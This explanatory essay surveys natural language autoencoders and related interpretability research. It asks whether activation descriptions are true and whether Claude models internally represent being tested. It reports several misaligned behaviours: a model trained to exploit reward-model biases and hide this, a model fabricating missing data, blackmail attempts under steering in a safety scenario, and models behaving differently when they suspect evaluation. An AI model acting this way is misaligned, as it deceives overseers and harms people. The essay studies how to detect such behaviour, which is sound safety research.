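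Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the user as Russian, starting well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

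The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on these examples would learn to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The team then searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence that the descriptions were informative, since the verbalizer could not have influenced the data.

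The most demanding test was an audit of a model with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained a variant of 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the variant to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the variant and succeeded only if it discovered that the variant had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

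Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the variant's training data, a result the team hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. An agent typically prompted the variant to show one of its habits, then found a description of the habit as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

Earlier work had already shown the researchers which layer to read, an advantage they wouldn't have with an unfamiliar model. When they trained autoencoders at their usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the variant's training data. These agents looked mainly in the data from the later stages of training. The autoencoder didn't help agents that could search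 only the pretraining documents, because they found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

### How many of the claims are true?

Some descriptions of the carrot poem included an introduction that wasn't in the prompt, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Researchers call fluent inventions like this confabulations. To count them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of ordinary text into separate claims and check each one against the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. For a passage about Korean royal history, for example, the verbalizer might correctly identify the dynasty but name the wrong king and invent a quotation. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

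The autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. For example, one passage gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. Yet the descriptions contain enough information that a judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

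More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. In Anthropic's models, their rate stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur. They compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims made at several positions were more likely to be true. The references to Russian pass this test easily because they appeared throughout the conversation. However, a persistent bias in the verbalizer would also recur. All these checks also concern claims about the text, and rereading the prompt can't verify a claim about what the model is planning.

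### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of activations from Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Dingeto replaced each claim with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The replacement made a clear difference for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

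The reconstruction still worked when the descriptions were paraphrased but got much worse when Dingeto masked their content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist of a description. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the gist, so many of the details may not be in the activation at all. The verbalizer has learned from Claude's lists to include details, and presumably it generates false ones when it can't extract any from the activation.

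A description can also score well by repeating the recent text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a reconstructor for Qwen 3 only the last 12 tokens of each text instead of a description. The reconstructor explained 0.64 of the variance, within the range Anthropic reports for full descriptions.

Conversely, training can fail to reward a description for true information. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations of length 1, which point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and left and right average to zero, so no guess does better on average than it would have done without the description. In general, if $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible expected error is

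$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert.$$

Here it is 2 both with and without the word "horizontal".

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps determine which is correct. On three open models, this kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, though the method still doesn't reward truth directly.

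### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï recounts an experiment on Qwen 2.5 that tested whether the reconstruction score depends on the descriptions being true. The researchers asked Claude for warm-start descriptions that were related to each text but false, and left the rest of the training unchanged. If the score did depend on truth, an autoencoder that began with false descriptions should either learn to produce true ones or score badly.

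| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one's descriptions contained about ten times as many plausible claims as the other's. Their reconstructions were probably similar partly because Claude's false descriptions still tended to quote the end of the text correctly, which helps the reconstructor a lot. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions less plausible.

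Reinforcement learning can undo part of the warm start, however. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every ordinary description, reinforcement learning soon removed it. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so it can remain after training. The experiment used a small model and relatively little data, and even its ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But it shows that a high reconstruction score isn't sufficient evidence that the claims are true.

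### The same score in a private language

Denamganaï proves a more general point, that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that replaces each possible text with another, such that no two texts get the same replacement. For example, $\sigma$ could exchange the words "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Now apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the exchange before it does anything else. The round trip is then

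$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

The reconstructed activations are exactly the same as before, so the score is too. But someone reading the new descriptions would think that a conversation about trademarks was about copyright. As in the theorem on arbitrary alignment maps, the test can miss a mismatch if the translator is flexible enough.

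The proof shows that private codes can score highly, but not that training produces them. Denamganaï accepts that high scores and understandable descriptions might go together in practice, and both the warm start and the penalty on changes of style favour ordinary English. Private codes have occurred in small experiments. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market listings, and in all five standard runs, parts of the verbalizer's descriptions contained false words that its reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto substituted an independently trained reconstructor, the share of claims in those parts that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

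Large autoencoders show less sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This makes a code based on exact wording or word order unlikely. These tests wouldn't detect a swap such as "trademark" for "copyright", because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the wrong meaning.

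Denamganaï's experiment with an outside reader is more relevant to that possibility. A reconstructor trained for Gemma 3 was as good as Qwen's own at using Qwen's descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's on one version of the test, so Gemma's describer and reconstructor may share some private conventions.

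### Telling a true account from a close false one

The test is multiple choice. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the type of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A judge, also a language model, read the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that the description supported.

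A judge can sometimes guess correctly without useful evidence, because the rivals may share something that gives them away. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description from a different conversation. The true account beat 56.3% of its rivals with the wrong description and 61.5% with the right one, so the right description closed 12% of the gap between 56.3% and a perfect score. For Gemma 3, it closed 26%. Letting the judge read the conversation itself closed 99.7%.

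The description was much better at identifying which conversation it came from. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the true account ranked above 86% of them, compared with about 50% by guessing. Other methods of reading activations also did poorly when the alternatives were close to the true account. An Activation Oracle's answers closed 19% of the gap for Gemma, and the logit lens's words closed at most 7% for either model.

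This is a hard test for a single description. The last activations in a reply may not contain every detail of the conversation, and a linear probe on the same activations closed only 17% of the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading many descriptions and looking for themes, which the test doesn't cover. But the test shows that one description can be clearly about the right conversation and still help little in choosing between two similar accounts of it.

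### Did the hint cause the answer?

Anyone with the transcript can solve those lineups without an autoencoder. Denamganaï therefore also tested a question that can't be answered from the transcript. Qwen 2.5 answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, after a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the model chose the hinted answer only because of the hint, and sometimes it would have chosen it anyway. The transcripts look the same in both cases, and the difference only shows when the model is run without the hint.

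A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell these cases apart. If we pick one case of each kind at random, the probe ranks them correctly 72–73% of the time for Qwen, depending on the set of questions, and 76–87% of the time for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. They covered the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. Judges who read the descriptions closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score. Apparently the activation contained some of the information, but the verbalizer left it out.

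Bazzani and Mossing ran a different version of the test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The model saw 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They kept only the final questions that the model got wrong. They counted the model as influenced if it answered correctly without the misleading mark, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then used the verbalizer's descriptions to try to tell the two groups apart.

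Scores on this test rose in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving, even when Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer more information. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe shows that this isn't always true, although that work used different hints and models.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

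Šekrst and Geld give a reason to expect such omissions. They distinguish identifying a state from explaining what it does. A description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activation. If so, the score would hardly change if the part about bad news were deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

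An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one related to the text hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we should expect this if wording helps the reconstruction whenever it points towards the right activation, whether or not it is true. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment didn't test explanations of what a state does.

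Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and use other methods to check them. Šekrst and Geld agree with this approach but object that it is hardest to apply where it matters most. Researchers knew the altered 3.5 Haiku's hidden objective because they had planted it, but they won't know the right answer for an ordinary model that they suspect of deception. The objection is less serious for problems that leave other traces, as the mistranslated training examples did.

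Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the two parts of a description separately and testing the explanatory part in the same way as the rhyme. Researchers would edit a claim such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" and see whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

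### The text, the reader's knowledge or the model's

A true description can also be uninformative about the model, because it may only repeat the input or draw on information already in the reader's weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) investigated this for two older kinds of reader, one trained on LatentQA and the other Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without further training.

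The tasks were to give facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the LatentQA reader got 64% right, and the same model did equally well from the original text without activations. For Ministral, which is of similar size, the scores were 61% with activations and 68% with the text alone. Patchscopes did worse for both models. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the LatentQA reader on most of the tasks. When the reader had knowledge that the model under study lacked, its answers often reflected that knowledge instead of the model's.

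Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, but a verbalizer is also a full language model with knowledge of its own. In the hidden-objective audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have recognised the chocolate in a recipe and supplied the phrase about reward models from its own weights. The phrase is still good evidence of what the model has learned, because the verbalizer got that knowledge from the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model was representing reward models at that moment.

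Bazzani and Mossing found tasks on which Qwen 3 is more accurate when it reads the verbalizer's descriptions than when it reads the document itself. They collected blog posts by people of different ages, passages from books written between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by speakers of nine native languages, and removed any that gave away the answer. They then asked Qwen 3 to state the writer's age group, the historical period or the writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions led to higher accuracy with almost every wording.

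This suggests that Qwen 3's activations contain information about authors that the model can't readily report. The warm start may also explain part of the result, because it trained the verbalizer to mention things like genre and setting. A copy of Qwen 3 with similar training on plain text might have done better too. The result also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen 3 was with the descriptions.

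In another test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 3 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a required tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it made up the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages included phrases like "mock license records". A judge looking for signs of fabrication had a false-alarm rate of only about 1% on honest transcripts. The descriptions revealed fabrications much more often in some training runs than in others, so the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

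### Rewarding true claims

Rewarding the verbalizer for accuracy is the most direct remedy for confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward for the last 50 steps of training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and with several continuations written by the model. This substantially increased the share of the verbalizer's claims about the text that were true. Performance on their other tests hardly changed, except that the verbalizer became less likely to detect concepts they had added to the activations.

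When the reward was used throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. One text came from a Korean language programme's announcement that offered Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the reward throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

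They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. These additions and the short factuality phase together improved results on most of their tests, but not on those for the authors' ages or the influence of hints. Longer training was less reliable. Descriptions of how the model had solved maths problems became more useful over the first 100 steps and then less useful, while the reconstruction kept improving.

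Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. Small predictors added during training train the model to keep chosen information in a form that a linear probe can read, so the probe can check the verbalizer's claims. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, an independent probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. This only works for information chosen in advance, so it loses some of the appeal of natural language autoencoders as a tool for discovery.

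The factuality reward has a similar restriction. Bazzani and Mossing told the judge to ignore claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. A verbalizer that describes the text accurately can therefore earn a high score whatever it claims about the model's intentions.

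## From an internal state to a belief: does the model think it is being tested?

AI companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, but these tests are only informative if a model behaves the same way in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Some models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but a model could also treat a prompt as a likely test without writing this down, so researchers look for signs of this in the activations.

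Finding the concept "test" in a model's internal state isn't enough to show that the model thinks it is being tested, since it also needs that concept to help a teacher write an exam. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositions, which combine concepts into something true or false, such as "this conversation is a test". He also distinguishes propositions from attitudes towards them, such as belief, desire or supposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has broken out, it could believe this or be trying to bring it about.

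Chalmers calls the attempt to recover attitudes *propositional interpretability*. It is a version of a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers imagines a "thought logger" that takes the computational facts about a neural network as input and lists the network's attitudes as they change. For example, it might record that a chess program judges, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

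Most existing methods give only part of such an entry. A sparse autoencoder lists concepts without showing how they combine. Chalmers describes a 2024 method that uses one probe to find people's names and another to find countries. It then uses the binding between their activations to work out, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But the researchers have to choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and the method doesn't distinguish a belief from a goal. The natural language autoencoder, which came later, writes whole sentences, so its descriptions can mention both a proposition and an attitude, though it is much less clear whether they get the attitude right.

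### Fifty descriptions per transcript

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

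Many claims in such descriptions are false, and nobody has a record of the model's beliefs to check this one against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions change in situations where the belief ought to change. They measured each transcript as follows:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out its calls to tools.
2. The verbalizer described the activation at each of these tokens.
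3. A language model graded each description for whether it showed awareness of an evaluation.
4. If at least one of the 50 descriptions did, the whole transcript counted as aware.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the automatic grader. Another grader checked whether the model itself had expressed awareness of being tested.

The grader was hard to design because it had to distinguish references to the model being tested from descriptions of the task. It didn't count "Indian chemistry exam format" as awareness, but it did count "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. But the second phrase only describes the task's resemblance to a benchmark, which a programmer could notice without believing that anyone was testing them.

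Requiring only one description out of 50 also makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly counting as aware, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.4.$$

By the same arithmetic, if a suspicion appeared at only 1% of a transcript's tokens, the sample would miss it about 60% of the time.

### Three ways to change what the model should believe

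The most obvious comparison is between evaluations and real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared seven evaluations of the model's conduct and nine evaluations of its abilities with ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic and conversations with users. They also included user conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards, since these can look a lot like safety tests.

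The measure counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The measure also counted 2 of the 50 coding sessions as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These two errors are what one would expect from a measure that sometimes detects the concept "evaluation" rather than the belief "this is an evaluation".

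For the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt. They scaled this difference to a tenth of the typical length of an activation, then added it to the model's activations at every layer or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it, even on multiple-choice exams where the model never mentioned a test.

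The researchers also had Claude rewrite the user prompts in 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. One chemistry question had asked the model to identify an unknown compound from four lettered options. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and asked which of the four fitted the data. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

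The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects a test in a fifth of its conversations.

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation would be simpler, but the question could prompt it to put together clues it hadn't connected while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation at a time, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it is less able to draw new conclusions of that kind.

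### "Fake" in the blackmail test

The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the verbalizer's measure of awareness was lower than the rate of the model's own statements. The researchers mainly attribute this to sampling, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the model mentioned the test in only a small part of each. But sampling can't fully explain the gap, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't express awareness. The verbalizer can apparently miss a suspicion even while the model is writing it down, so a low score is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

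The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, gives separate evidence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the model read versions of the blackmail scenario. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. They then removed the lens vectors for 28 tokens of this kind, including "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran each of six prompts 30 times.

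Removing the vectors reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from none to 13 in 180 runs. The vectors therefore affect the model's behaviour, roughly as one would expect if they represented a suspicion of being tested. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, typically reasoning that it was wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

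The word "fake" alone doesn't show what the model considers fake. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team, and when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The word referred to the search results in the first case and to the model's own work in the second. The researchers had to look at the context to get from the word to a proposition.

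Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the three comparisons on Opus 4.6, scoring each activation by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. Steering changed the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations, and more realistic prompts lowered it on all 11. When a position flagged by the verbalizer's descriptions is compared with an unflagged one, the flagged position has the higher lens score about 85% of the time. The two methods are quite different but seem to be detecting something related.

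### A belief about testing or a reaction to artificial prompts?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between evaluations and real use, but object that none of the three comparisons shows that it is a belief about testing. A state that detected only artificial prompts, or the layout of a benchmark question, would also be more active in evaluations. Rewriting the chemistry question would weaken it too, because the rewrite removed the exam layout along with the other signs of a test. The steering vector came from a prompt about testing, so adding it could strengthen the concept of testing without making the model believe anything about its situation. The agreement between the lens and the verbalizer doesn't show that the state is a belief either, since both could be detecting artificiality.

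Experiments on smaller models show that the worry is realistic. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Earlier probes had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova crossed the two by rewriting user requests as benchmark questions and by adding conversational text from a benchmark of dialogues. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probes labelled "evaluation":

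| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently detected the benchmark layout rather than the style, since rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without that layout had almost no effect. Devbunova concludes that the probe in the last column learned the real distinction, but this is doubtful, because it labelled the opening line of every dialogue "evaluation" even though these lines contain little to suggest a test. It may instead have learned to recognise which collection each text came from.

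*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when open models judged for themselves whether a text came from an evaluation. On ordinary transcripts, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 ranked an evaluation above a real conversation 68% of the time. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, this fell to 51%, no better than guessing.

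These models are much smaller than Opus 4.6, and format can't explain everything about the larger model. The blackmail scenario doesn't look like an exam question, but it does look contrived, so the broader version of the objection still applies. A better experiment would use artificial text that isn't a test of the model, such as a practice exam question pasted in by a student, or a novelist's request for help with a scene in which a machine blackmails an engineer. If the state represents "someone is testing me", it should be weak in both conversations, provided that the model has enough evidence of what the user is doing, whereas a state that represents artificial text should be strong in both.

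### Scoring the case against four conditions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees. The conditions were written for a general internal marker of truth that would apply to any sentence, so they need some adaptation to apply to the single proposition "this is a test".

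**Accuracy** means that the state is mostly right in cases where the model should know the answer. A model's beliefs can help explain why it performs well only if they are mostly true. The Opus 4.6 measure does reasonably well, because it flagged few of the coding sessions and many more of the transcripts from some evaluations. But in 6 of the 16 evaluations it flagged no more than 5% of transcripts, and nobody knows whether the model failed to recognise those tests or the measure failed to detect that it had.

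High accuracy also isn't enough to show that a probe detects belief. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences, much as benchmark layout coincides with evaluation.

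**Coherence** means that the attitudes fit together. A model that strongly believes "this is a test" should strongly disbelieve "this is a real request", and rewording either sentence shouldn't change its attitude. None of the three comparisons on Opus 4.6 tests this directly, and the results for open models aren't encouraging. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests. Compliance averaged 18% with the original wording, 12% when the prompt said the situation was real, and 13% when it said that a grader would assess the response. If a belief about testing controlled the models' behaviour, one would expect the two added messages to have opposite effects, but both lowered compliance. The models may have taken both as signs that the answer mattered.

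A state satisfies **uniformity** if researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects. Steering Opus 4.6 with vectors from one pair of prompts changed the descriptions in six different evaluations, which is some evidence of uniformity. Using one verbalizer throughout is weaker evidence, because it could produce similar descriptions for different states.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a vector captures one general state. Noël built 36 "evaluation" directions for each of ten small open models by combining six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Directions built with the same wording from different sets of tasks were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, but the cosine averaged only 0.37 when the wordings differed. Across four models from one family, changing only the prompts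 that suggested ordinary use made the correlation between model size and score range from −0.82 to 0.94, so whether awareness seemed to increase or decrease with size could depend on the wording. The Opus 4.6 vectors came from the same kind of contrast, so the steering is worth repeating with other wordings.

**Use** requires the state to affect the output as a belief would. A model that believes umbrellas keep people dry should recommend one for a walk in the rain, and reversing that belief should make its advice worse. The blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence on this condition, because removing the vectors changed what the model did as well as what it said about tests. But the main study used a different model, and thinking "this story is made up" could have discouraged blackmail as effectively as thinking "someone is testing me".

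Herrmann and Levinstein explain why it is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses grammatical information. Changing a subject from plural to singular should change "are" to "is", whatever else is going on in the model. But a belief's effect on behavior also depends on the model's goals. A model with the goal of appearing safe would behave better if it suspected a test, while a model already committed to behaving well might act the same either way.

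The evidence is decent on accuracy and use, mixed on uniformity, and almost untested on coherence. That is enough to take the measure seriously as a warning that a safety test may not reflect real use. Opus 4.6 probably has internal states that help distinguish many tests from ordinary conversations, but the experiments so far don't establish the stronger claim that one of these states is the belief "I am being tested".

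Chalmers uses a broader category of attitudes that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. Researchers can therefore study a language model's attitudes without settling the objection that it has no mind and so can't believe anything. They still have to show which proposition a state represents.

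### Can the network alone fix what its states are about?

A more basic objection is that even knowing every weight and activation may not be enough to determine what a model's internal states are about. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and their exact double on Twin Earth both say "water". Putnam argued that the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, even if nothing in their heads reflects the difference. The view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings is called *externalism*, and Chalmers says that the most popular theories of mental content are externalist.

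Suppose engineers on both planets train the same network on identical text. They end up with the same weights, and the same prompt produces the same activations. If externalism holds for language models, the state that represents H₂O in one network represents XYZ in the other. The neural-level description then doesn't determine what the state represents, however much time and computing power go into studying it.

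The belief "this is a test" depends on the surroundings in an even simpler way. Anthropic could run the blackmail scenario as an evaluation, and a novelist could paste the same text into the same model. Every activation would match, but "this" would refer to a different conversation each time, and the belief would be true only in the evaluation.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model's states refer to the outside world at all. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Mandelkern and Linzen, who used externalist arguments in 2023 to claim that a model's words can refer. They also cite Piantadosi and Hill, who argued in 2022 that meaning can come from the roles concepts play inside a system. Twin Earth is much less of a problem for this second view.

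One of Chalmers's replies to externalism is to study *narrow content*, the part of content that depends only on what is inside the system. He thinks that all mental states have narrow content as well as the wider kind. Interpreters could also use a description that fits both planets, such as "the clear liquid around here". Ignoring the difference between the planets loses very little when predicting behaviour, because the two networks assign the same probabilities to the next word after any given text. A researcher doesn't need to know which planet a model is on to find out whether suspecting a test changes its answers.

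But narrow content doesn't determine whether the state means "test" or "artificial prompt". Šekrst and Geld connect this to an old difficulty for theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a state is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, it could stand for Texas, for just those three cities, or for big cities in the southern United States. Researchers can rule out some of these candidates by using more varied prompts or by testing how the rest of the network uses the state.

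Another reply is to add the missing facts to the description. Chalmers allows an interpreter to use facts about the environment, though he notes that it isn't obvious in advance which ones matter and that some may be unknown. He also counts a network's history among the computational facts about it. On some theories, a state represents whatever it reliably indicated during learning, so training records could help to choose between "test" and "artificial prompt". They would favour "test" if the state developed because it helped the model recognise when something would grade its answers, or the layout if it developed because exam questions have a predictable layout.

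In the Twin Earth case, a record of the training text wouldn't be enough, because the text is the same on both planets. The interpreter would also have to know which liquid the writers called "water".
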